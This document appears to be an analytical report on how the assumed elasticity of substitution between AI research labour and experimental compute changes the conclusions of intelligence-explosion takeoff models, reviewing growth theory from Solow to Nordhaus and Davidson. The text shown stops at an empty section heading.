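# How the Assumed Elasticity Between Thinking and Experiments Changes the Conclusions of AI Takeoff Models

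## What the elasticity measures and why one is the dividing value

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster, so that progress keeps accelerating. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Economists and AI researchers have since expressed it in equations called takeoff models, where takeoff is the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. In these models, the same feedback loop can make progress accelerate without end, settle into steady growth or slow down, depending on the numbers used in the equations. The models therefore don't support Good's view that an explosion would certainly follow once a machine could design better machines.

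The elasticity of substitution, which economists write as σ (sigma), measures how well one input to production can replace another. In takeoff models, the inputs are thinking and experiments. If the amount of experiments stays constant and their other parameters have commonly assumed values, many of these models produce runaway progress when σ is above one and progress that levels off when σ is below one.

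An AI laboratory that cannot get more chips must divide the ones it has between running AI researchers, which read, reason and write code, and running experiments, which are mostly training runs that test whether new ideas work. Economists call the thinking and coding cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, inference compute runs the AI researchers, and training compute builds the model that the laboratory eventually releases. People often call any of these "compute", which causes confusion. For example, the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes only inference compute, and Tadepalli warns that it therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion.

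Now suppose the laboratory discovers an algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher. It can run twice as many on the same chips, but its capacity for experiments stays the same. How much faster does its research go?

### Thinking in place of experiments

σ is the percentage change in the ratio in which a cost-minimising producer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose the price of cognitive labour falls a thousandfold relative to the price of research compute. At σ = 0.5, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of labour to compute about 32-fold. Because the relative price of labour has fallen by more than that, spending on labour relative to compute falls to about 1/32 of its old level. At σ = 1, the ratio of labour to compute rises a thousandfold and the budget split does not change. At σ = 1.5, the ratio rises about 32,000-fold,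 and spending on labour relative to compute rises about 32-fold.

When the elasticity is below one, an input becomes unimportant as it becomes abundant, and nearly all spending goes to whatever is still scarce. When it is above one, the abundant input comes to receive most of the spending.

To put σ into a model of research, most authors use a CES production function, where CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution: σ is the same at every ratio of the inputs. With K for research compute, L for cognitive labour and F for the effective research effort that they jointly produce, the function is

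F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight γ lies between zero and one and sets how much compute counts at the start. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) carries the same information as σ:

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

So ρ is negative when σ is below one, zero when σ equals one and positive when σ is above one. Doubling both inputs always doubles F. The interesting case is the laboratory, where only L grows.

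If σ is below one, the inputs are gross complements. The exponent on L is then negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. In the Leontief case, where σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing.

The formula is undefined at σ = 1 because it would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ L^(1−γ). With this function, each one percent of extra labour adds (1 − γ) percent to research effort, however much labour there already is.

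If σ is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes. The labour term grows without bound and eventually becomes much larger than the compute term. The function also gives a positive amount of research when K is zero, so assuming that σ is above one at every input ratio implies that AI research could continue without experiments, only more slowly.

### The ceiling on research with fixed chips

Choose units so that today's research compute and today's cognitive labour both equal one. Research effort then also equals one. Keep K at one, let L grow without limit and take ρ below zero. The term L^ρ vanishes, and what remains is

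F = γ^(1/ρ).

This is the ceiling, the fastest that research can go with unlimited cognitive labour and today's experiments, as a multiple of today's pace. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives ceilings for a range of values of ρ with γ at one half. The table below uses the same γ. Most of its ceilings appear in that note, and the remaining entries were calculated for this report from the CES formula.

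| σ | ρ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 3.1 | 24 | 310 | about 1 million |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 43 | 3,200 | none |

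The last column changes sharply as σ approaches one, but the column for ten times the labour hardly changes once σ is above about 0.8. A laboratory that multiplied its researchers by ten and carefully measured the result would therefore struggle to distinguish σ = 0.91 from σ = 1.05, even though only σ = 0.91 implies a ceiling.

The ceilings depend heavily on γ, which Forethought describes as less important for its purposes. In the units chosen here, γ is the share of research effort that compute accounts for today. At σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), the ceiling is 32 if that share is one half, about 8 if it is two thirds, and about 410 if it is 0.3. The ceiling varies as much across these shares as it does between quite different values of σ.

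The figures also depend on the assumption that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort. If researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling effort less than doubles the pace, and the ceiling on the pace is lower than the figures suggest. For example, if the pace rises with the square root of effort, a ceiling of 32 on effort becomes a ceiling of under 6 on the pace.

### Closing the loop

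So far the supply of AI researchers has grown from outside the model. In an intelligence explosion it grows because research succeeds. Modelling this requires an idea production function, an equation for the rate of technical progress given research effort and the technology already in hand. The usual choice goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, it reads

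dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

A is the quality of the laboratory's algorithms. One can think of it as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions one concrete measure, the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on that measure A rose 700-fold.

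The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, four times the effort yields twice the progress. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, θA^(φ−1) F^λ. If φ is below one, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, which economists summarise as ideas getting harder to find. If φ is above one, each takes less effort.

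The loop then closes in four steps.

1. An AI system arrives that can fully replace a human AI researcher. Running one copy costs c units of effective computing power.
2. Better algorithms get more work out of each inference chip, so the laboratory can run A × K_inf / c copies, where K_inf is its inference compute.
3. Total cognitive labour is the human staff H plus these copies: L = H + A × K_inf / c.
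4. As A rises, the human term becomes negligible and L grows in proportion to A. Double the quality of the algorithms and the number of researchers working on the next algorithms doubles too.

Whitfill and Wu keep everything except A constant. The laboratory gets no new chips for experiments, inference or training, and hires nobody. Any explosion in this model is therefore a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms alone. They justify the restriction by their interest in the short run, since chip factories take years to build. They also hold the four parameters σ, γ, φ and λ constant, which is a stronger assumption than it looks because A may rise by a factor of a million. In the model, a higher A increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability.

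In an equation of the form dA/dt = cA^p, where c is a positive constant, the exponent p determines how A grows. If p is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises, and A increases only as a power of time. If p equals one, growth is exponential. If p is above one, the growth rate rises with A, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. An exponent just above one need not mean a sudden event. If A is initially tripling every year, the singularity is less than two years away when p = 1.5 and nine years away when p = 1.1.

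It remains to find p, and this is where σ enters.

With σ below one, F cannot exceed its ceiling. Once labour is plentiful, F is nearly constant and the equation becomes dA/dt ≈ constant × A^φ, with φ alone as the exponent.

When σ equals one, F = K^γ L^(1−γ). Because L is proportional to A, F^λ is proportional to A^((1−γ)λ), and the total exponent on A is φ + (1 − γ)λ.

With σ above one, F ends up proportional to L and therefore to A. The exponent is φ + λ.

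Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth follow directly:

| Elasticity | Explosive growth if and only if |
|---|---|
| σ < 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

A low elasticity badly weakens the case for an explosion because, as the first row shows, an explosion would then require φ, the exponent on past technology, to be above one. If it were, a constant human staff would already have produced explosive growth without AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that "fairly implausible", and the historical evidence supports them. Cunningham and colleagues note that φ is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

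Technology in this model keeps improving even without an explosion. A σ below one puts a ceiling on research effort, but with φ = 2/3 and effort at that ceiling, A eventually grows with the cube of time. It has no upper limit, though its growth rate keeps falling.

Growth theorists first worked out the mathematics for economies that accumulate capital, and it does not determine the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI laboratories at 2.58 using one definition of the experimental input and at about zero using another.

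### An elasticity above one is not enough

The last row of the conditions still contains a hurdle. Modellers usually express it through the returns to research,

r = λ/(1 − φ).

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses β for 1 − φ, so r = λ/β. When φ is below one, φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to r > 1.

r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains why the threshold is one with a stylised system that reinvests a tenth of its output. With 200 units of input, it produces 20 units and reinvests 2, so its inputs grow by 1%. If doubling the inputs to 400 only doubles the output to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and growth is still 1%. If the output instead quadruples to 80, it reinvests 8 units and growth rises to 2%. At 800 units of input, growth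 would be 4%. Both versions have a feedback loop, but growth accelerates only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

There is little evidence on r for software, and what exists puts it close to the threshold of one. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, of about 1.4 for the training efficiency of image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for a class of problem solvers. Forethought itself puts r for AI software at around one, possibly slightly higher. Cunningham and colleagues also get about one by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which triples every year, by the growth of research inputs, which also roughly triple.

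None of these figures deserves much confidence. Erdil and colleagues point out that the right measure of research input is often unknown, and that the available measures often don't fit the data significantly better than the implausible assumption that research effort has no effect. Such data can hardly distinguish an r of 0.9 from an r of 1.2, yet if σ is safely above one, the loop fizzles out at 0.9 and explodes at 1.2.

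At σ = 1 an explosion requires a higher r, because labour makes up only part of research effort. The condition becomes (1 − γ)r > 1, where 1 − γ is labour's share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes this share to be 0.7, since labour accounts for around 70% of American spending on research and development. That would require r above 1.43. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) look at AI laboratories, where computing is a much larger expense. They guess that compute takes about two thirds of research spending, which leaves one third for labour and requires r above 3. By their calculation, this correction puts all their central estimates of r below the threshold for an explosion, although some had been above one.

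The 70% figure describes research across the whole economy, so the lower share seems a better starting point for a model of an AI laboratory. The lower share makes an explosion less likely at σ = 1, and this effect doesn't depend on σ being low.

### The path before the limit

The three conditions describe where the system ends up as A goes to infinity. They change abruptly at σ = 1, but the table of research effort suggests that a laboratory's path over the next thousandfold increase in cognitive labour changes continuously as σ crosses that value. Working out how long acceleration lasts requires looking at the loop at a given moment.

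Let s be labour's share of marginal research output, meaning the percentage by which research effort rises when cognitive labour rises by one percent. From the CES function,

s = (1 − γ)L^ρ / [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ].

This quantity is observable in principle. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimises its costs, s equals labour's share of its research budget. If the laboratory does not, its budget still reflects what its managers believe about s.

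Now raise A by one percent. Cognitive labour rises by one percent with it, research effort by s percent, and F^λ by λs percent. The direct effect of A^φ adds another φ percent. Altogether dA/dt rises by φ + λs percent. The growth rate of A increases only if that total is greater than one percent, and rearranging φ + λs > 1 gives

s > 1/r.

Acceleration lasts as long as labour's share, s, exceeds 1/r. The three limiting conditions are special cases of this rule. The elasticity, σ, determines the direction and speed of the change in s as labour grows. If σ is below one, s falls towards zero. If σ equals one, s stays at 1 − γ, and if σ is above one, s rises towards one.

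The arithmetic in the following example is original to this report. In the example, r = 3 and labour's share starts at one half when AI takes over the research. Acceleration continues only while that share stays above one third. With γ = 0.5 and K = 1, the formula for s shows that acceleration ends when L^ρ has fallen to one half, which happens when labour has grown by a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|).

| σ | ρ | Growth of labour before acceleration ends | Research effort at that point | Growth rate of A at that point, relative to the start |
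|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.15 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32-fold | 4.2 | 1.33 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | about 1 million-fold | 315 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0 | never ends | – | – |

(The last column assumes no duplication of effort, λ = 1. The growth factors for labour match the ceilings in the earlier table only because r is 3 here. At r = 4 they would be about 16, 243 and 3.5 billion.)

Raising σ from 0.71 to 0.83 lengthens the acceleration more than fivefold, and raising it further to 0.95 lengthens it by another factor of about 30,000. The only change between 0.95 and 1 is that a very long acceleration becomes endless. For practical purposes, a laboratory with σ = 0.95 in this example has had its explosion by the time the growth rate peaks, because its algorithms are then a million times as efficient as at the start.

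The last column shows how much the growth rate rises. With σ = 0.71, it rises by 15% over the whole episode. Even when acceleration lasts until labour has grown a million-fold, the growth rate only triples. Labour's share starts just one sixth above the threshold and falls throughout, so growth accelerates only weakly, without the near-vertical rise that the million-fold figure might suggest.

The example also favours acceleration because its r of 3 is well above most estimates for software. At r = 2 with the same starting share, acceleration never begins if σ is one or less, because labour's share starts at the threshold and cannot rise. The same happens at r = 3 if labour's share starts at one third, as Ho and Whitfill's guess about laboratory budgets implies.

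In its note on compute bottlenecks, Forethought considers values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely for AI research (σ between 0.83 and 1). It argues that the choice of value within that range makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, so compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion. This is roughly right about the CES curve, though the table of research effort shows a threefold gap, 10 against 32, after only three orders of magnitude. But the curve shows only how fast research goes with a given amount of labour, not whether the loop is speeding up or slowing down. In the worked example with σ = 0.83, the growth rate starts to fall after labour has grown 32-fold, well inside the stage that Forethought treats as early, even though research is still several times faster than before automation.

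Writers who define an explosion by its limiting behavior will classify such cases differently from writers who ask about the next few years. Tadepalli requires the growth rate to keep rising in proportion to A as A goes to infinity, to exclude temporary spurts. Cunningham and colleagues use a local test, φ + λs > 1 in the notation used here, and remark that even a local acceleration would be notable. The local test seems more useful to anyone who has to prepare for an explosion, because no laboratory will reach the limit. Forethought observes that accelerating growth is in practice always part of an S-curve, since returns eventually fall as a technology nears its physical bounds.

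The limit can also mislead in the other direction. With σ = 1.05, r = 1.5 and labour's share again starting at one half, both conditions for an explosion hold, because σ and r are both above one. But growth speeds up only after labour's share reaches two thirds, and at this elasticity the share rises so slowly that labour must first grow about a million-fold. Until then the growth rate falls, to roughly a third of its initial value if λ = 1. By the limiting definition, this laboratory has an intelligence explosion and the one with σ = 0.95 and r = 3 does not.

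## Growth-theory conditions for a singularity, 1956 to 2021

Decades before anyone modelled an AI laboratory, economists knew that an elasticity of one separates two kinds of long-run growth. They found this in a simpler feedback loop, where an economy saves part of its output, invests the savings in machines and buildings, and uses those to produce more. Capital (K) accumulates in this loop, as algorithms do in the laboratory, but more output cannot increase the supply of labour (L).

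### Growth from saving alone

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Robert Solow responded to models by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar in which every machine needs a fixed number of workers, so that σ = 0. Such an economy grows steadily only if its saving rate, its need for capital and the growth of its labour force happen to match. Otherwise it drifts into rising unemployment or prolonged inflation. Solow attributed this result to the fixed proportions. He called that kind of assumption "crucial", meaning "one on which the conclusions do depend sensitively", and replaced it by letting capital substitute for labour.

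Let k be capital per worker, f(k) output per worker, n the growth rate of the labour force and v the fraction of output that people save. (Solow writes s for the saving rate, but s already denotes labour's share of research.) Then

dk/dt = v f(k) − nk.

Saving adds to capital per worker, and new workers dilute it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, each extra machine adds so much less output than the one before that the two effects eventually balance and capital per worker stops rising. A higher saving rate therefore makes people richer in the long run, but it doesn't make their incomes keep growing faster.

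Solow also solved an example with σ = 2, the function Y = (a√K + √L)². Output per unit of capital never falls below a², however few workers there are. If va² exceeds n, where v is the saving rate and n is the growth rate of the workforce, capital always grows faster than the workforce, so capital and income per worker rise without limit.

John Pitchford extended this to every elasticity in an article of 1960, which Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky (2004), in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics*, include as their opening chapter. Dividing the CES function by K gives

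Y/K = [γ + (1 − γ)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

If σ is above one, then ρ is positive, so the labour term shrinks toward zero as capital per worker grows. Output per unit of capital falls, but never below γ^(1/ρ). The same expression gave the ceiling on research with fixed chips. It is an upper limit when ρ is negative and a lower limit when ρ is positive.

Capital grows at the rate v × Y/K, so it can never grow more slowly than v times that floor. Saving alone therefore sustains growth in income per worker if

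vγ^(1/ρ) > n.

No invention is necessary. At σ = 1 or below there is no floor, and saving alone cannot do it at any rate.

With a constant labour force, n is zero and any σ above one is enough. A growing labour force requires a considerably higher σ. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of income, people save a fifth of output, and the labour force grows by 1% a year. The floor on output per unit of capital is then γ^(1/ρ)/3 per year, and the elasticity would have to exceed about 2.4. Olivier de La Grandville, in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, likewise finds a threshold elasticity above which income per person permanently grows faster than technical progress. Even with a constant labour force, growth can be tiny. At σ = 1.25, the same capital and saving figures give a minimum growth rate of 0.03% a year.

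This growth does not accelerate either. Once labour hardly matters, output is proportional to capital, which economists call an AK model. Investment is then also proportional to capital, so growth is exponential, as in the research loop when p equals one. Pitchford shows that the growth rate falls towards this long-run rate and never drops below it.

The exponent p cannot exceed one here, because doubling both inputs only doubles output. A singularity needs an input with increasing returns. Technology is the obvious candidate, since any number of workers and machines can use the same idea at once.

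### Tasks and the Baumol effect

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, the last of whom proposed the standard idea production function, brought technology and automation into the loop. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which began as a working paper in 2017 and became a book chapter in 2019, divide production into a continuum of tasks. Workers perform each task until someone automates it, and capital performs it from then on. The tasks combine through a CES function, so σ is now a task elasticity, the elasticity between one task and another. If capital performs a fraction m of the tasks and each input is spread evenly over its own tasks, output is

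Y = A[m^(1−ρ)K^ρ + (1 − m)^(1−ρ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When m is fixed, this is the CES function again, and the elasticity between tasks is also the elasticity between capital and labour. Further automation changes the weights.

They assume σ below one. An earlier task model by the economist Joseph Zeira had σ = 1. In that model, capital's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that are automated, and long-run growth rises with that fraction. Two centuries of automation should therefore have raised both, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

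An elasticity below one can explain the stability through the Baumol effect. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, as agriculture and manufacturing have done, while slow-improving services expand. In the task model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is

[m/(1 − m)]^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ.

Automation raises the first factor, while capital accumulation lowers the second. Capital accumulation makes automated goods cheaper, and because ρ is negative, people then spend less on them in total. In one simulation, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks becomes automated every year. The automated fraction approaches 100%, yet growth is steady and workers still earn about two thirds of all income. According to a footnote, sufficiently fast automation would instead drive capital's share to 100%.

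How tightly does the Baumol effect bind? Take a fixed m, let capital grow without limit, and the production function gives a ceiling on output of

(1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the same workers would produce with no automation. The chapter does not tabulate this expression, but the numbers are instructive.

| Automated fraction of tasks | Ceiling at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
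| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

So partial automation with σ below one cannot produce endless growth, but the limit may be vastly higher than anything an economy has reached. Although the high figures assume that workers move without loss into the few remaining tasks and that accumulating capital costs nothing, a Baumol effect does not imply that automation would have only a modest effect on growth.

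### Automating research

Aghion and colleagues then apply the task model to research. In this version, goods production uses only workers and ideas, Y = AL, and the economy invests part of its output in capital that performs research tasks. When the duplication exponent λ equals one, the idea production function is A^φ times a CES combination of capital and the number of researchers, S.

If the automated fraction of research tasks rises once and then stays constant, the effect on growth depends on σ. With σ below one, researchers remain the scarce input. Technology reaches a higher level, but its long-run growth rate does not change if φ is below one. With σ = 1, the long-run growth rate rises. With σ above one, research eventually depends on capital alone, and growth explodes under fairly general conditions.

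They consider σ below one the natural case because, in that last result, researchers are dispensable and ordinary capital accumulation can cause an explosion. This is a fair argument against a high elasticity, but a much weaker one against a value just above one. As the laboratory with σ = 1.05 showed, growth may then slow for a very long time before it accelerates, so the economy could look ordinary for centuries.

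Matters change if automation never stops. Let a fraction q of the remaining human research tasks become automated every year. The same researchers then crowd into ever fewer tasks, and their effective number grows at the rate q/(1 − σ). If the actual number of researchers is constant and φ lies between zero and one, technology grows in the long run at

q / [(1 − σ)(1 − φ)].

With σ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and q = 1%, growth is 4% a year. The elasticity determines how much growth each round of automation yields, and progress here does not level off even though the elasticity is below one. Charles Jones and Chris Tonetti later extended this case.

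### When growth explodes

Continuous automation still gives only steady growth. Aghion and colleagues construct four examples in which growth accelerates, and they distinguish two outcomes. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on every date, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity.

Begin with an economy in which capital performs every task in goods production. Output is Y = AK, and its growth rate is

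g + vA − δ,

where g is the growth rate of technology and δ the rate at which capital wears out. If A were constant, this would be Solow and Pitchford's steady growth. Because A grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and the result is a Type I explosion.

Fully automating research has a stronger effect. The idea production function becomes dA/dt = KA^φ, and because better ideas also yield more capital, a singularity follows whenever φ > 0. In the simpler equation dA/dt = A^(1+φ), the singularity arrives at time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level of technology. The condition φ > 0 is the same as the research-loop condition when σ > 1 and λ = 1.

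The elasticity σ no longer appears in either example because capital performs all the tasks, leaving no scarce human input for it to complement. When σ is below one, the step from 99% to 100% automation matters so much in this model because it removes a ceiling, perhaps a very high one, on research effort.

At σ = 1 full automation is unnecessary. Let capital perform a fraction α of goods tasks and a fraction κ of research tasks, and let η be the exponent on technology in goods production, so that Y = A^η K^α L^(1−α). With φ below one and constant numbers of workers and researchers, a singularity occurs if

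[η/(1 − α)] × [κ/(1 − φ)] > 1.

The first factor measures how strongly better technology raises the capital stock, and the second measures how strongly more capital improves technology. An explosion requires their product to exceed one. If α, κ and φ all equal one half, any η above one half is enough. The published proof has an error in its last step, which Charles Jones acknowledges in later notes on the chapter. He credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct proof of the condition.

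This threshold is lower than the one for an AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, where labour's share times r had to exceed one at σ = 1. Here, with η = 1 and α at one third, κ times r needs to exceed only two thirds, because the economy also reinvests its growing output in machines.

The remaining example separates cognitive from physical tasks. AI improves its own productivity at cognitive tasks, A_c, according to dA_c/dt = A_c^(1+ω), so A_c becomes infinite in finite time if ω is positive. Output also explodes if the elasticity of substitution σ between cognitive and physical tasks is at least one. If σ is below one, physical tasks hold output back unless the AI can also speed up innovation in those tasks without running into a physical limit.

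Aghion and colleagues doubt that several of these conditions hold. Some essential task may resist automation. Ideas may become so much harder to find that φ is negative. AI could relieve this problem if the cause is that human researchers must learn ever more before they can contribute, but it could not replenish the supply of ideas if the best ones are used up. Faster innovation might also discourage human research, since each invention would earn profits for a shorter time before the next one displaced it.

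Their most interesting objection applies even after full automation. The examples give all tasks the same productivity, A. If productivity can rise without limit in some tasks but not in others, and σ is below one, the tasks with limited productivity constrain growth, whoever performs them. Computing speed rose about 100-billion-fold between 1943 and 2016, while thermodynamics limited power plants to modest gains in efficiency, and economic growth did not accelerate. So σ still limits growth, now as the elasticity between tasks that capital improves at different speeds.

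### Nordhaus's two routes and his tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether any of this was visible in the data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) considers two ways rapid progress in computing could lead to rapid growth of the whole economy. He first circulated it in 2015, and the details below come from his revised draft of January 2017.

On the demand side, consumers in the model divide their spending between a fast-improving good, information, and a stagnant one, handicrafts. If the elasticity between the two goods is above one, spending shifts towards information as it gets cheaper, and total consumption eventually grows as fast as productivity in the information sector. If it is below one, spending shifts towards handicrafts, and consumption growth slows to the rate of productivity growth in that sector. Even in the first case, the economy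 cannot grow faster than its fastest sector, so demand alone never produces a singularity.

The supply-side route adds to Pitchford's economy the assumption that the productivity of information capital rises at a constant rate. With σ below one, capital's share of income and the growth rate of output per worker both fall towards zero. With σ equal to one, growth is steady. With σ above one, output becomes proportional to capital, as in Pitchford's case, but output per unit of capital keeps rising. The growth rate then rises exponentially but never becomes infinite, so Nordhaus's "Singularity" is a Type I explosion.

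Nordhaus simulates this with σ = 1.25, constant labour and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. In the earlier example with fixed technology, the same elasticity gave a growth floor of 0.03% a year. If that floor rises by 10% a year, it passes 20% after 70 years, so the explosion comes from combining σ above one with improving machines. Wages also explode, even though workers' share of income approaches zero.

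He examined the demand side by comparing prices and spending across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. Spending shares tended to fall where prices fell fastest, which suggests an elasticity below one. This shift in spending has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. He proposed six tests for the supply side.

| What the supply-side route predicts | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result |
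|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Estimates near one, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
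| Information capital a growing part of all capital | Growing, but from a low base | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Two of the six tests passed, both weakly. Nordhaus counted the Singularity as having arrived once growth exceeded 20% a year. Extrapolating the two positive trends put that about a century or more away, and he concluded that "the Singularity is not near". The list of tests changed between versions, but the number of passes apparently stayed at two. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on an early version, reports four rejections out of six, and a commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the published article, counts two passes out of seven.

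The tests are good evidence that no such explosion was under way by about 2015, but weaker evidence about what would follow if AI began to do research. Nordhaus's model takes the rate of innovation as given, so it leaves out the feedback from better technology to faster research, and five of his six tests check for an acceleration that has already begun. Only the first test concerns σ. It measures substitution between capital and labour across the whole economy, and the estimates did not show whether that elasticity was above or below one.

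The table below compares the loops for a constant workforce. The first three result columns assume a fixed automated fraction of tasks below 100%, and the research row assumes λ = 1 and φ < 1.

| Loop | σ < 1 | σ = 1 | σ > 1 | Every task automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in goods, fixed technology | Output levels off | Growth slows towards zero | Steady exponential growth | Steady exponential growth |
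| Tasks in goods, capital improving at a constant rate | Output levels off | Steady exponential growth | Growth rate rises without bound | Growth rate rises without bound |
| Tasks in research, Y = AL | Growth slows towards zero | Singularity if φ + κ > 1 | Singularity if φ > 0 | Singularity if φ > 0 |

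## How the reviews of explosive growth treated bottlenecks, 2021 to 2023

Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs of a growth explosion. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked how likely one was if AI learned to do human work. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether economics gave it reason to dismiss its own forecasts of advanced AI. He defined explosive growth as gross world product (the output of the whole world economy) growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

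This definition depends on how fast the economy grows, whereas in the models so far growth was explosive if its rate kept rising. An economy that grows at a steady 35% a year meets the 30% definition without accelerating. With an elasticity σ below one and some tasks left to humans permanently, growth cannot accelerate forever, but it can still exceed 30% for years.

### Davidson's two elasticities

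Davidson begins with estimates that world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes the acceleration to accumulable inputs, which grow when output grows. Until about 1880 labour was accumulable, because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, and more output no longer led to more people. AI systems that could do any human job more cheaply would restore the feedback, since output can buy them. He concedes that the figures from before 1500 are poor, and that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

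His model extends the one by Aghion and colleagues. It has an elasticity between capital and labour in goods production and another between capital and labour in research:

Y = A^η F(K, L)^d W^(1−d)

dA/dt = A^φ G(K, L)^b W^(1−b)

F and G are CES functions, and W is a fixed supply of land and natural resources. The exponents d and b give the returns to expanding capital and labour together. If d = 0.9, doubling capital and labour raises output by 87%. Davidson sets d and b to 0.9 and η to 1. He sets φ to −2, which is close to an estimate for American research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The last column below applies these values to each of his conditions.

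| σ in goods | σ in research | Growth keeps accelerating if | With these values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 | No |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 or d ≥ 1 | No |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | ηb > 1 − φ | No (0.9 against 3) |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | ηb/(1 − d) > 1 − φ | Yes (9 against 3) |

So machines must become good substitutes for people in both sectors. But the second row changes if land doesn't matter. Then d equals one, and an elasticity above one in goods is enough. When both elasticities equal one, the outcome depends on capital's share of income, which was about 40% and would have to exceed 75% in both goods and research.

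Davidson treats σ as something AI could raise and doesn't defend a particular value, so the question becomes whether AI will raise it above one. Takeoff models of a laboratory usually hold σ constant throughout the explosion, and their σ measures how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Davidson's σ can't measure this, because K in his research equation covers all machines. Once AI does the research, the chips that run the AI researchers and the chips that run experiments are the same input, so his model can't represent a laboratory with plenty of thinking but too few experiments.

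His list of possible bottlenecks includes experiments, along with regulation, extracting and transporting materials, and the time people need to adjust. He gives less than a 50% chance that any bottleneck would prevent 30% growth. To support this estimate, he cites the rewards for removing bottlenecks, China's growth of nearly 10% a year over four decades, and companies that already grow at 30%. This is thin support for a judgement on which the whole forecast depends, and he says he spent very little time on the question.

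He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century at more than 30%, and the chance of explosive growth if it did at more than one third. Multiplying these lower bounds gives his overall forecast of more than 10%. Elsewhere in the same work, he puts his actual estimate at about 30% by 2100. He doubted that growth would explode within the following two decades, because Nordhaus's tests showed no sign of it.

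### Trammell and Korinek's conditions

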